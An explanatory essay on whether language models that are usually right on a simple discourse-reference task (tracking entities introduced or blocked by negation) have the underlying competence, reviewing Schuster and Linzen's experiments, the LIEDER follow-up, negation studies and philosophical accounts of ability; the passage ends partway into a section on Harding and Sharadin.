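# When a language model is usually right on a simple discourse task, does it have the competence?

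## What do competence, performance and ceiling mean, and what is in dispute?

After the sentence "John owns a dog but he doesn't own a cat", a speaker of English can go on to talk about the dog ("The dog follows him wherever he goes") but not about the cat. In *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity*, Schuster and Linzen (2022) gave a test of this kind to people and to OpenAI's language models GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020). People made almost no errors, while the models mostly did better than guessing but worse than people.

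A model that is usually right on such sentences may have the ability to follow what a text has introduced but use it unreliably. It may have only part of the ability, or it may lack the ability and get most items right in some other way. GPT-2 and GPT-3 are long out of date, but the same three explanations are possible whenever a newer model is usually right on a task where people are almost always right.

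*Performance* is what a person or model does on a given test under given conditions. *Competence* is the underlying knowledge or capacity that explains success at a kind of task. A score is at *ceiling* when it is at the maximum, or so close to it that the test can no longer show differences. For example, if one group of people gets 99% and another gets 100%, the test can't show which group follows texts better. *Chance level* is the score that guessing would produce, such as 50% with two options.

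### How a language model gets a score

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given some words, it computes how likely each possible next word is (strictly, each token, which may be only a piece of a word). The probability of a whole continuation then follows by multiplication. For a context C and a continuation made of the words w1, w2 and so on up to wn:

P(w1 … wn | C) = P(w1 | C) × P(w2 | C, w1) × … × P(wn | C, w1 … wn−1)

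So a researcher can test the model without asking it a question. In a *continuation comparison*, the researcher gives the model a context and counts the item as correct if the model assigns a higher probability to the fitting continuation than to the unfitting one. The item counts the same whether the fitting continuation is a hundred times more probable or barely more probable.

The simplest version takes one continuation and two contexts. "It has a red collar" ought to be more probable after "John owns a dog" than after "John doesn't own a dog". Schuster and Linzen saw a flaw in this. The two contexts give two separate probability distributions, and the raw numbers can differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the dog. Suppose that after "John owns a dog" some other continuation is overwhelmingly likely. It takes up most of the probability and leaves little for anything else, red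 collars included. Their remedy was a control continuation, "It is not a big deal", which refers to no dog and fits both contexts. Writing R for the continuation about the collar and N for the control, they compared this share across the two contexts:

P(R | C) / (P(R | C) + P(N | C))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that R and N each have a probability of 0.001 after "owns a dog", so R's share is 50%. After "doesn't own a dog", R has 0.002 and N has 0.018, so R's share is 10%. The model is wrong if we compare R's raw probabilities, because 0.001 is less than 0.002, but right if we compare its shares, because 50% is more than 10%.

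The sentence about the dog and the cat needs no control, since both continuations follow the same context. But "dog" may simply be a likelier word than "cat", so Schuster and Linzen wrote each item in four arrangements, swapping the two nouns and the order of the "owns" and "doesn't own" clauses. A model that always preferred "dog" would be right on two of the four arrangements, which is chance level. A stricter measure, *systematicity*, counts an item as correct only if the model gets all four arrangements right. The model that always preferred "dog" would score zero on this measure, while one that guessed at random on each arrangement would succeed on one item in sixteen.

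### Competence and performance

The technical use of "competence" and "performance" comes from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language", from performance, "the actual use of language in concrete situations". Performance would directly reflect competence only in an ideal speaker, who had no memory limits, lapses of attention or slips of the tongue. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, so the linguist has to work back from it to the rules the speaker has mastered.

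One of Chomsky's examples shows how someone can fail despite having the competence: "The man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out is a friend ..." Most readers get lost in this sentence, but it breaks no rule of English. It means that the students recognized a boy, the boy pointed out a man, and the man is the speaker's friend. The reader has to remember "the man" and "the boy" while taking in a third clause, before reaching the verb that goes with either. Chomsky attributed the difficulty to the limits of memory. Such a sentence is grammatical, which is a matter of competence, but hardly acceptable, which is a matter of performance. Readers can work it out with pencil and paper, which is a good reason to think they had the knowledge all along.

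A model can also succeed without competence, and Schuster and Linzen describe how this could happen in their simpler, single-noun test. The "it" in the control continuation, "It is not a big deal", doesn't refer to anything in particular. A model might have learned from its training text only that this kind of "it" often follows a negated clause. It would then favour the control continuation after "John doesn't own a dog" and pass the item without connecting the negation with the dog. Schuster and Linzen used sentences with two nouns partly to rule this out. Each sentence contains both a plain clause and a negated one, so the learned association with negation doesn't help the model choose between the dog and the cat.

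Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) caution in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* that a single test result, whether a pass or a fail, does not prove whether a model has a capacity.

It is less clear that the distinction applies to language models. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, observes that many human failures have temporary causes, which an experimenter can control for to reveal the competence. A language model does not get tired or nervous, and the closest parallels Millière finds are inside the network. Researchers who alter a model's internal activity sometimes find that the model has misrepresented a feature of a sentence that it is able to represent, or that several internal circuits compete to influence the output. Such a model would have a capacity that its behaviour does not always show. That is the part of Chomsky's contrast that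 matters for interpreting test scores, although his contrast was specifically about knowledge of grammar.

### Discourse entities and negation

Lauri Karttunen described the regularity behind the dog-and-cat test in *Discourse Referents* (1969), half a century before GPT-2. He imagined a machine that reads a text and keeps a file on every individual the text mentions. Proper names are fairly easy to handle, because a new name means a new file. Indefinite noun phrases such as "a car" are harder, because only some of them require a new file. The text can continue with "It is black" or "The car is black" after "Bill has a car", but not after "Bill doesn't have a car". By Karttunen's definition, an indefinite noun phrase establishes a "discourse referent" if and only if it justifies a later pronoun or definite noun phrase that refers back to the same thing. Schuster and Linzen call such a referent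 a *discourse entity*.

A discourse entity doesn't have to exist outside the text. A writer can go on to describe the unicorn's gold mane after "Bill saw a unicorn" but not after "Bill didn't see a unicorn", even though unicorns don't exist in either case.

Negation has this effect because of what a negated sentence means. The negation of "Pedro owns a donkey" means that he owns none, not that there is some donkey he doesn't own, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discourse Representation Theory* points out. A later "it" or "the donkey" presupposes a particular animal, and the text hasn't supplied one. Irene Heim's 1982 theory, file change semantics, makes Karttunen's filing system precise. According to the summary in *Heim (1982): File Change Semantics and Anaphora*, an indefinite opens a new file card, a definite noun phrase requires an existing card, and negation confines any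 card opened within its scope to that scope. If the card is missing, the later sentence's presupposition fails, so the sentence has no truth value rather than being false. This fits the impression that "The cat follows him wherever he goes" is odd rather than untrue when John has no cat.

A text can sometimes refer back to something mentioned after the word "not". "Bill didn't see a misprint" can mean that Bill missed a particular misprint, and on that reading the text may go on to discuss it. Two negatives can cancel out, so "John didn't fail to find an answer" allows "The answer was even right". Other words block reference without "not", as in "John failed to find an answer" or "John wants to catch a fish". On Karttunen's general account, a referent appears when the speaker asserts or presupposes that such a thing exists. Someone who has this competence therefore has to work out what the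 whole sentence commits the speaker to, not just spot a negative word.

### Which competence is at issue

Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024), divide linguistic competence into formal and functional competence. *Formal* competence is getting the form of a language right: how words are built, what they mean, and the rules and statistical patterns by which they combine. *Functional* competence is using language to do things in the world, which draws on reasoning, world knowledge, social understanding and the ability to keep track of a situation. The researchers state that they do not mean Chomsky's contrast between competence and performance, because the two are often hard to separate in both people and models.

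They base the division on evidence from the human brain. People with severe aphasia, who have lost almost all their language, may still be able to play chess and solve arithmetic problems, and the brain's language areas respond to sentences but not to arithmetic. They judged that the models of the time had near-human formal competence in English but patchy functional competence. The evidence reviewed in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) supports the same broad distinction. But formal competence is itself uneven. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) reports that, despite high average scores on BLiMP, a benchmark of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, some models are near-perfect on some phenomena and far below chance on others.

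Mahowald and colleagues classify the failures that Schuster and Linzen found as failures of functional competence. They cite "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown" as a mistake in modelling a situation, unlike those humans make. Part of their reason is that the brain's language areas do not appear to track structure above the clause, so other areas probably connect longer stretches of text. But they also count compositional meaning, the way a sentence gets its meaning from its words and their combination, as part of formal competence. The compositional meaning of "he doesn't own a cat" is what leaves no cat to talk about, and Schuster and Linzen attributed the failures to the models not having learned the meaning of abstract words such as negation markers.

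Discourse reference draws on both. A reader has to work out which noun phrases in a sentence introduce an entity, and then use the result to interpret the next sentence. We can't tell from a wrong answer which step failed. This competence is part of *entity tracking*, which means keeping account of which entities a text has introduced and how their states change. The dog-and-cat test covers only whether an entity has been introduced, since the dog's state doesn't change.

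### The disputed inference

With these terms in place, the argument from test scores to a missing competence has four steps:

1. People score at ceiling on the task.
2. So the task is easy, and what it tests is the competence.
3. The model scores lower on the same task.
4. So the model lacks the competence.

Schuster and Linzen's conclusion is more careful than step 4. They wrote that the models tend to choose the right continuation but do not do so reliably, and that even a model as large as GPT-3 does "not fully acquire" the basics of entity tracking. "Not fully" could mean that part of the ability is missing, or that the ability is there but works only some of the time.

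Step 1 is a factual claim about people, and critics doubt that it always holds. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner uses "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated picture of human competence.

The objection to step 2 concerns *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. People might pass the test by tracking entities while a model passes by some shortcut, so how each arrives at an answer matters too. Schuster and Linzen warned that high accuracy on their test is necessary for human-like entity tracking but may not be sufficient.

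Step 3 is valid only if the people and the model took the same test. Van Duijn and colleagues note that human participants may get instructions, practice trials and attention checks, while a model gets only the test items.

Most of the objections are to the inference from the lower score to step 4. Millière and Rathkopf, in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of competence. The cause may instead be an *auxiliary demand*, something the test requires that isn't part of the competence. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) gives the example of a model that makes mistakes about the letters in "strawberry". The model may receive the word as three chunks, with no direct access to the letters, and in that case its trouble is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. On this view, we can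 infer from a failure that a model lacks a capacity only if there is no equally good explanation on which the model has it. A separate, statistical objection to step 4 concerns how much a score between chance and ceiling can reveal about what produced it. Philosophers of ability add that a person can be able to do something and still sometimes fail when they try.

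## What did language models get wrong on simple discourse tasks?

Schuster and Linzen tested four sizes of GPT-2, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers inside a network that training adjusts), and the largest GPT-3, with an estimated 175 billion. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on roughly 8 billion tokens of text and GPT-3 on about 500 billion. Schuster and Linzen ran two experiments, then checked sentences that the models generated themselves.

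### Contexts with one noun phrase

The first experiment had 64 items. Schuster and Linzen wrote 16 base contexts by hand and turned each into four contrasts. Each contrast pairs a context that introduces an entity with one that doesn't:

- "Michael baked a cake" and "Michael didn't bake a cake"
- "Michael baked a cake" and "Michael wants to bake a cake"
- "I know that Michael baked a cake" and "I doubt that Michael baked a cake"
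- "Michael managed to bake a cake" and "Michael failed to bake a cake"

Either context can continue with a remark about the cake ("It was the best thing at the picnic") or with the control remark, "It's not a big deal". Write R for the remark about the cake, N for the control, C1 for the context that introduces a cake and C0 for the one that doesn't. The model is right on an item if R's share, rather than its raw probability, is larger after C1:

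P(R | C1) / (P(R | C1) + P(N | C1)) > P(R | C0) / (P(R | C0) + P(N | C0))

The inequality holds exactly when the ratio of R's probability to N's is higher after C1 than after C0. A model can therefore pass because of the control alone, since an item counts as correct if R is equally probable in both contexts and N is more probable after C0. So the shortcut of linking negation with an "it" that refers to nothing would have worked here.

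On three of the four contrasts, the models were right on almost every item. On "know" and "doubt", all five were at about chance.

People were not perfect on these items either. They followed the expected pattern on every item with "didn't" and "failed to", but often chose the remark about the cake after "wants to" and "doubt". Some participants explained that they had taken the past tense for a grammatical mistake. "It will be the best thing at the picnic" would make sense after "Michael wants to bake a cake". With "doubt", they seem to have read the continuation as a reason for doubting. If someone doubts that Carla got a pet rat and adds "It is very noisy at night", the noise may be why Carla wouldn't have wanted one.

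When Schuster and Linzen compared the "know" and "doubt" answers item by item, the models' answers differed from people's, which suggests that people and models did not simply find the same items hard. All five models agreed with one another on fewer than a third of the items. The second experiment used new items to avoid these ambiguities and block the shortcut.

### Contexts with two noun phrases

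The dog-and-cat sentence comes from this second experiment, which again used 16 base contexts and four contrasts. Each combination came in four arrangements, making 256 contexts. Each context was used in two comparisons, for a total of 512 items.

After "Mary found a shirt at the store but she didn't find a hat", the model should give "The shirt is blue" a higher probability than "The hat is blue". In a second comparison, the right answer is the noun that did *not* introduce an entity, so the model should prefer "The hat that she tried on didn't fit" to the same sentence about the shirt. That sentence introduces its own hat, so it doesn't need one from the context.

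The second kind of comparison tests for another shortcut, favouring whichever noun was in the affirmative clause. A model that merely did this would do well on "The shirt is blue" but would fail on the sentence about trying things on. The smallest GPT-2 showed this bias on the items with negation. GPT-3 was above chance on both kinds of comparison in all four contrasts, so the bias can't explain its scores.

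People chose the expected continuation on almost all items, including those with "wants to" and "doubt", so the new items had fixed the earlier problem. All the models were below ceiling. GPT-3 did best throughout and the smallest GPT-2 did worst. When the continuation referred back to the context, every model except the smallest was above chance on three of the contrasts, but only GPT-3 was clearly above chance on "wants to". The GPT-2 models did worse when the continuation introduced a new hat or cat. Schuster and Linzen did not find this surprising, because the model has to work out which noun introduced an entity and also recognize that the new sentence doesn't refer back to anything.

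Scores fell sharply on the stricter measure, which requires the right answer in all four arrangements. *LIEDER* (Zhu and Frank, 2024), a follow-up study, reports that GPT-3 scored barely above 50% on this measure and the other models scored lower. GPT-3's score is still far above the one in sixteen expected from guessing.

In some of these failures, the context didn't change the model's preference. The smallest GPT-2 preferred the same noun in all four arrangements on 52.3% of items. If it favoured the shirt after "Mary found a shirt", it also favoured it after "she didn't find a shirt". The next smallest GPT-2 did this on 43.8% of items, and GPT-3 on only 7%.

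GPT-3 failed in a different way from the smallest GPT-2. On half the items, the words "found" and "didn't find" made no difference to which noun the smallest GPT-2 preferred. GPT-3 stuck to one noun regardless of context on only 7% of items, although it missed at least one arrangement on nearly half. On most of the items it failed, its preference changed with the context, but not always correctly. Both models did worse than people on the same test.

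### Sentences the models generated

Schuster and Linzen acknowledged that comparing two fixed continuations has a weakness, which is that the model may hardly ever produce either one. If "The dog follows him wherever he goes" and "The cat follows him wherever he goes" are both extremely improbable, comparing their probabilities may reveal little about the text the model would actually write.

So they also had GPT-3 and the largest GPT-2 write one sentence, beginning with "the", after each context from the second experiment. A graduate student in linguistics who did not know the purpose of the study then marked which expressions probably referred back to a noun in the context.

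Given the prompt "Chris managed to knit a hat but failed to knit a bag", GPT-3 wrote that the bag was not stuffed. Because Chris failed to knit the bag, the prompt had not introduced one to refer to. In GPT-3's sentences, 21.1% of the expressions made this kind of error, and 52.3% referred to something the prompt had introduced. For the largest GPT-2, the figures were 22.3% and 43.8%. GPT-3 referred to the right noun about two and a half times as often as to the wrong one, and GPT-2 about twice as often.

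These figures show that the errors were not confined to improbable sentences, but they don't measure how often GPT-3 made such errors in ordinary text. Schuster and Linzen made the sentences start with "the" because this produced many more references back to the prompt. Some of those references may also have been legitimate. After "Michael wants to bake a cake", a sentence about what the cake will be like is natural, as participants in the first experiment had pointed out. Schuster and Linzen give no human figure for this test.

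### The conclusions and the forecast

Schuster and Linzen concluded that the models do not combine indefinite noun phrases with words like "not" and "failed" as people do. They connected this with a debate about whether a system trained only on text can come to understand language. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had argued in 2020 that it can't, because text gives no access to meaning or to speakers' intentions. Bender and Koller's thought experiments concerned knowledge of the world, but Schuster and Linzen thought their own results pointed to a further gap in how models handle the meanings of abstract words. They also noted that the models had been trained on orders of magnitude more language than any human learner encounters and still did not fully succeed.

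They concluded from this that training on even more data was unlikely to lead to human-like processing of discourse entities. They expected more from changes to the models. A network could have an explicit memory for entities, much like Heim's file cards, or it could learn from sentences that linguists had annotated with their meanings. It could also learn in settings where words are connected to things, so that "Arthur owns a dog" is paired with an actual dog and "Arthur doesn't own a dog" is not.

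Schuster and Linzen's own results gave some reason to doubt their forecast. Larger models were more systematic than smaller ones, and Schuster and Linzen suggested that models learn more stable generalizations when they are larger or trained on more data. They had no results from models larger than GPT-3, so they based the forecast on how far GPT-3 still was from people rather than on evidence that improvement had stopped.

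They also warned that high accuracy might not be enough, and asked researchers not to use the items to test models trained on similar examples. Such a model would probably score much better without having learned anything more general.

### Splitting one score into four requirements

The 2022 experiments showed that models made mistakes but not which rule they were breaking. Zhu and Frank built a new set of items to find out. They called it LIEDER, short for Linguistically-Informed Evaluation for Discourse Entity Recognition. It covers four requirements that semanticists have described:

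- *Existence*: a definite phrase such as "the dog" needs an entity to refer to. "John doesn't own a dog. The dog barks at night" breaks this rule.
- *Uniqueness*: a singular definite phrase needs exactly one suitable entity. "The dog barks at night" is odd after "John owns a dog and Mark owns a dog too", because it isn't clear which dog is meant.
- *Plurality*: a plural definite phrase needs more than one. "The dogs bark at night" is odd if only John owns a dog.
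- *Novelty*: an indefinite phrase introduces a new entity. In "John owns a dog and Mark owns a dog too", the second "a dog" brings in a second dog and doesn't refer to John's.

Schuster and Linzen had tested only existence. To cover the other requirements, Zhu and Frank used the same noun in both clauses and made one, both or neither of the clauses negative. They followed each context with a singular or a plural sentence.

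| Context | "The dog is very cute" | "The dogs are very cute" |
|---|---|---|
| John owns a dog but Mark doesn't own a dog. | fits | odd |
| John doesn't own a dog but Mark owns a dog. | fits | odd |
| John owns a dog and Mark owns a dog too. | odd | fits |
| John doesn't own a dog and Mark doesn't own a dog either. | odd | odd |

Three of the eight combinations fit and five are odd. A model that has learned the requirements should give each fitting combination a higher probability than each odd one, which makes 3 × 5 = 15 comparisons. Four of these comparisons use the singular sentence in both combinations, three use the plural sentence in both, and eight use one of each. Zhu and Frank ran each comparison on 16 sets of sentences.

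They tested five models from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and two from OpenAI, babbage-002 and davinci-002. They also recruited 80 people to rate how acceptable each continuation was on a scale from 1 to 7. People counted as correct on a comparison if their average rating was higher for the fitting combination.

All the models were at or near ceiling when tested on existence, preferring "The dog is very cute" after a context with one dog over the same sentence after a context with none. They were also near ceiling on the comparisons that used only the plural sentence.

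Language models had trouble with sentences saying that both John and Mark owned a dog. "The dog is very cute" should be less probable after such a sentence than after "John owns a dog but Mark doesn't own a dog". On this comparison, only the largest Llama 3 model did better than chance, while people scored 75%. In one of the comparisons with two dogs, accuracy fell as the Llama 2 models got bigger.

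There are two ways to explain this failure. The models might not have learned uniqueness, in which case "the dog" would be acceptable even after two dogs had been introduced. Or they might not have applied novelty, in which case the second "a dog" would not introduce another dog. In Heim's terms, the model would have two file cards in the first case and only one in the second.

Zhu and Frank favoured the second explanation, partly because all the models preferred "The dog is very cute" to "The dogs are very cute" when there was only one dog. They took this to show knowledge of uniqueness. This is weak evidence, because a model would have the same preference if it had learned only that "the dogs" requires more than one dog. Zhu and Frank themselves list this comparison under plurality.

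In their next, more informative experiment, they changed the context to "John owns a dog and Mark owns a different dog", and the models' accuracy rose significantly. This is hard to explain if the models had not learned uniqueness, because mentioning a second dog would then not make them less likely to use "the dog". The models also avoided the singular more clearly in a further experiment with the context "John owns two dogs and Mark doesn't own a dog".

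The cause is still uncertain because both changes add a cue in the wording. The phrase "a different dog" or the plural "dogs" might make a singular "The dog" less likely through word association, without any count of the dogs. Even so, novelty is the better of the two explanations. Zhu and Frank suggested that the models might follow a rule of thumb that different nouns refer to different entities. This rule works for "a cat and a dog" but fails when two people each own "a dog".

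The separate scores support the claim that the models have learned that "the dog" needs a dog and that "the dogs" needs several, but often fail to treat a repeated "a dog" as introducing another one. A single overall score would have shown only that they are worse than people at recognizing discourse entities, which might have led us to the much broader conclusion that they lack the competence.

Even "lacks this part" may be too strong, because accuracy rose when the wording made the second dog explicit. The models could use the information that there were two dogs when they had it, but they could not dependably get it from the indefinite article alone. Zhu and Frank drew a narrow conclusion, that the models lack knowledge of novelty "when minimal information is given", and a broad one, that the models have yet to reach human-level language understanding. The results support the narrow conclusion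 much better.

The high scores on existence also don't mean that these models would have passed the 2022 test. In LIEDER, the context with no dogs has two negative clauses and the context with one dog has one, so a model could do well just by assigning "the dog" a lower probability after more negation. Schuster and Linzen's second experiment ruled this out by putting one affirmative and one negative clause in every context.

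### The effect of distance

LIEDER also found a possible cause of the unsystematic answers in 2022. "The dog is very cute" fits equally well whether it is John or Mark who owns a dog. But on more than half of the items, all the models gave it a higher probability when the owner was mentioned second, which puts the dog closer to the sentence that refers to it.

Zhu and Frank found the same pattern in Schuster and Linzen's data. GPT-2 and GPT-3 were significantly more accurate when the clause that introduced the entity came last. A bias like this can lower a strict score much more than it lowers ordinary accuracy. Suppose that a model responds correctly to negation but also tends to favour the most recent noun. Both influences favour the dog after "John doesn't own a cat but he owns a dog", but they conflict after "John owns a dog but he doesn't own a cat". If the model always chose the most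 recent noun when they conflicted, it would get two of the four arrangements right. If it did so in only one of the two conflicting arrangements, it would get three of the four right and still get no credit on the strict measure.

People also preferred the nearer dog on a majority of items, so Zhu and Frank's results don't support the claim in their introduction that strong sensitivity to distance is a difference between models and people. They add that the effect need not be a deficiency and may reflect how people use language. The difference was that distance did not stop people from noticing when there were two dogs.

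So a model can be unsystematic partly because of a tendency it shares with people. The tendency showed in people's graded ratings of sentences that were all acceptable, but Schuster and Linzen's participants still picked the right noun almost every time. It was apparently strong enough in the models to change some of their answers.

### Where scores stand now

No one appears to have published a full rerun of either set of items on the models of 2025 and 2026, so there are no current scores to compare with GPT-3's. Part of the reason is that both tests need the probability a model assigns to a given sentence, which isn't available for many commercial models. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) wanted to test GPT-4o in *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions* but couldn't, mainly for this reason. Schuster and Linzen's check on generated sentences doesn't need these probabilities, so researchers could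 repeat it on any current model.

*Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions* comes closest to a retest. Zhu and colleagues tested four Llama 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, along with babbage-002 and davinci-002. One of their experiments compared "The farmer owned a cow" with "The farmer didn't own a cow", each followed by a sentence saying that it was away on the meadow. All six models correctly gave this sentence a higher probability after the affirmative context.

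The models did worse with double negation. "It was not the case that the farmer didn't own a cow" means there was a cow, so the same continuation fits. Three of the six models had difficulty, and the two with 8 billion parameters tended to wrongly prefer the continuation after the single negation. People also found double negation harder, but they were reliably above chance.

Zhu and colleagues then put "in fact" at the start of the continuation, which doesn't change whether there is a cow. This helped most of the models with double negation but reversed the basic result. All the models now gave the continuation a higher probability after "The farmer didn't own a cow" than after "The farmer owned a cow". People's choices stayed the same. Zhu and colleagues concluded that the models rely on particular words and do not grasp negation systematically.

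The reversal may show less than that. Zhu and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the words in the continuation, including "in fact", and compared the totals across two different contexts. But "in fact" may be more likely after a negative sentence ("The farmer didn't own a cow. In fact, he had never seen one"). If so, the total could rise even if the model gave a low probability to the words about the cow. Schuster and Linzen's control was meant to solve this problem. Here the control could be "In fact, it's not a big deal", which would get the same boost from its opening words. For LIEDER, Zhu and Frank did repeat their comparisons with a control of this kind, and the results were much the same.

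On other tests, newer models range from excellent to poor. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, found that two models with about 70 billion parameters scored near the maximum, and well above people, when tracking objects that move in a short story. Neither model was redesigned in the way Schuster and Linzen had recommended, which counts against their forecast, although the task is different.

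Newer models can still mishandle negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models ordinary questions and then the same questions with a negation, such as "What is *not* the capital of Spain?" Among the questions that a model had first answered correctly, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer to the negated version 52% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so about 40% of the time. The rates for all eight models ranged from 37% to 71%. Open-weight models were more likely to repeat an answer when they had been more confident of it. A model that makes this mistake might still pass the dog-and-cat test, which doesn't require it to come up with an alternative answer.

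*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) also gives reason to doubt Schuster and Linzen's suggestion that such errors mean a model hasn't learned what negation is. It reports that open-weight models often answer questions with negation incorrectly even though they have internal components that process the negation correctly. Attention modules in the late layers promote simple shortcuts, which make the answers wrong. When the researchers disabled those modules, accuracy improved greatly.

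## What is it to have an ability that is not used reliably?

Good golfers sometimes miss easy putts, and one miss doesn't show that they can't putt. So people can fail at things they are able to do. Philosophers have argued for more than a century about what "able" means in such cases. Their accounts lead to different conclusions about whether a model like GPT-3, which usually picked the right noun but sometimes didn't, had the ability to pick it.

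### The simple conditional analysis

G. E. Moore suggested in 1912 that a person could have done something if they would have done it had they chosen to. Later versions replace choosing with trying. On the *simple conditional analysis*, someone is able to do A if and only if they would do A if they tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) points out that this roughly matches what we ordinarily say people can and can't do. Most people would whistle if they tried, and nobody would jump over a house if they tried.

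J. L. Austin's counterexample, from a footnote in *Ifs and Cans* (1956), is a very short putt that he misses. He kicks himself because he could have holed it. He means that he could have holed it in the conditions exactly as they were, not that he would have holed it in different conditions or if he had tried, since he did try. One reply is that something must have caused the miss, and that he couldn't have succeeded with this cause present. Austin grants that a modern belief in science may lead us to agree, but he denies that the ordinary word "can" carries this belief. In that ordinary sense, an ability is "inherently liable not to produce success, on occasion". He adds that further experiments might confirm that he could have made that very putt.

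With language models, those further experiments have to use items that are similar to the failed one but have different names, nouns and verbs. The researcher learns nothing new by repeating a failed item, because in a continuation comparison a model gives the same sentences the same probabilities every time.

Keith Lehrer found a counterexample of the opposite kind in 1968, in which the conditional is true but the ability is missing. Someone has a pathological aversion to small red candies, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. This person would take one if they chose to, but they can't bring themselves to choose it and are unable to touch one. Vetter and Jaster (2017) give a similar example in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*. A woman in a coma would raise her arm if she tried, because she could only try if she were no longer in the coma. It doesn't follow that she can raise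 her arm now.

A defender of the conditional analysis can answer Austin by distinguishing two kinds of ability. Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) illustrates the distinction with baseball. "Jian can hit a home run" ascribes a *generic* ability, which isn't tied to any particular time. "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch" ascribes a *specific* one. A trained tennis player miles from any court has the generic ability to serve but not the specific one.

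The defender can then say that the conditional analysis concerns only specific abilities. The golfer lacked the specific ability to make that putt but kept the generic ability to make putts like it. Vetter and Jaster point out that, on this reply, if you try to pick up a coin and it slips, you were unable to pick it up. Every failed attempt then proves a specific inability, so a specific ability can never be unreliable.

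Claims about what language models can do are usually generic. For example, a wrong answer about Mary's shirt and hat doesn't refute the generic claim that GPT-3 can tell which noun a text may refer back to. It refutes, at most, the specific claim that GPT-3 can do this for the sentence about Mary.

### Abilities as possibilities

David Lewis (1976) and the linguist Angelika Kratzer (1977) treated "can" as a word for possibility. On their account, someone can do A if their doing A is compatible with certain facts, and the conversational context determines which facts. Suppose Jane knows how to ride a bike but a thief has taken hers. She can ride in the sense that her riding is compatible with the facts about her body and training, but not in the sense that also takes the theft into account. The account handles the difference between generic and specific abilities well, because we hold more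 facts fixed when we talk about a specific ability.

It can be possible for someone to do something they lack the ability to do. Anthony Kenny (1975) gives the example of a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime. The player did it, so it was possible, but we wouldn't say that the player has the ability.

Kenny had a second, more formal objection. In standard logics of possibility, with ◇ for "it is possible that", this principle holds:

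◇(A or B) → (◇A or ◇B)

If it is possible that one of two things happens, then at least one of them is possible. Ability doesn't seem to work this way. Anyone is able to pick a card that is either red or black from a face-down pack, but nobody is able to pick a red card on request, nor a black one. If being able to do something just meant doing it in some possible situation, the first ability would guarantee one of the other two.

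A model that guessed at random on the dog-and-cat test would be in the same position. It would always choose either the dog or the cat, so for every item there is a possible run in which it chooses correctly. On the simplest possibility account, it would therefore have the ability to choose the right animal.

One repair, proposed by Jaster (2020) in *Agents' Abilities*, is to require success in a sufficient proportion of possible situations instead of just one. For intentional actions, the relevant situations are those in which the agent intends to perform the action. On this account, the golfer can miss sometimes and still be able to putt, but the darts player does not count as able. One golfer can also be more able than another. But whether someone has an ability then depends on what proportion is sufficient.

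### Dispositions and masks

A glass is fragile even if it never breaks. Fragility is a *disposition*, a property that an object shows only in certain circumstances. A glass packed in styrofoam is still fragile even though it wouldn't break if struck, so being fragile doesn't just mean that the glass would break if struck. Philosophers say that the packaging *masks* the disposition.

Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara proposed that abilities work in the same way. On Fara's version, someone has the ability to do A in certain circumstances if and only if they have a disposition to do A when they try in those circumstances. Vihvelin holds that an ability may be a bundle of dispositions. These accounts explain how someone can fail to do something and still have the ability to do it. A gymnast who tries to do a handstand on a rocking boat and falls still has whatever makes them good at handstands,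 but the boat stops it from working.

If a model's abilities can be masked, it can have an ability and still give a wrong answer. A badly chosen prompt might act as a mask, or one process inside the network might interfere with another. But someone who claims that an ability is masked should be able to identify the mask and show that the model succeeds without it. Otherwise, they could attribute any failure to a mask. Austin's missed putt is a difficult case because nothing like a rocking boat interfered with it.

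The dispositional accounts also have trouble with Lehrer's kind of case. The woman in the coma may still have every disposition needed to raise her arm if she tried. Fara replies that nothing has a disposition to respond to circumstances it can't be in. On this view, a rubber ball nailed to a wall has no disposition to bounce when dropped. Randolph Clarke objects that salt would then stop being soluble whenever someone sealed it in an unbreakable container. Vihvelin answers that "able" varies with context, and that in some contexts we may say the woman can raise her arm but can't try to.

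Vetter and Jaster raise two further problems that matter for language models. One is that an ability need not be reliable. Usain Bolt is able to run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, but he has no disposition to do so when he tries, because he almost always fails. The other is that many abilities don't involve trying at all. Someone who understands French will understand a conversation at the next table even while trying not to listen. Following a text is an ability of this sort, and it is hard to see what "trying" would add when a network computes the probability of a sentence. Vetter (2019), in *Are abilities dispositions?*, concludes that the account based on trying fails as a general theory of ability.

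The same paper rejects, as a general theory of ability, an approach from the theory of knowledge that makes no reference to trying. Ernest Sosa defines a competence as a disposition, based in the person who has it, that would make success highly likely in suitably normal conditions. Sosa and other philosophers in this tradition hold that a true belief is knowledge only if it is true because of the believer's competence, so a lucky guess can be true without being knowledge. Whether or not the approach works as a general theory of ability, a model's percentage of correct answers can't show whether its success comes from competence, as Sosa requires. A model that always prefers "dog" is right about "John owns a dog but he doesn't own a cat", but its success has nothing to do with what John owns.

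### Harding and Sharadin's account

Harding and Sharadin adapt the conditional analysis to language models. They first identify the model with the trained function at its core, which takes in a list of tokens and scores how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The prompt, the method of choosing tokens from the scores and the splitting of text into tokens are *background conditions*, which can change while the model stays the same.

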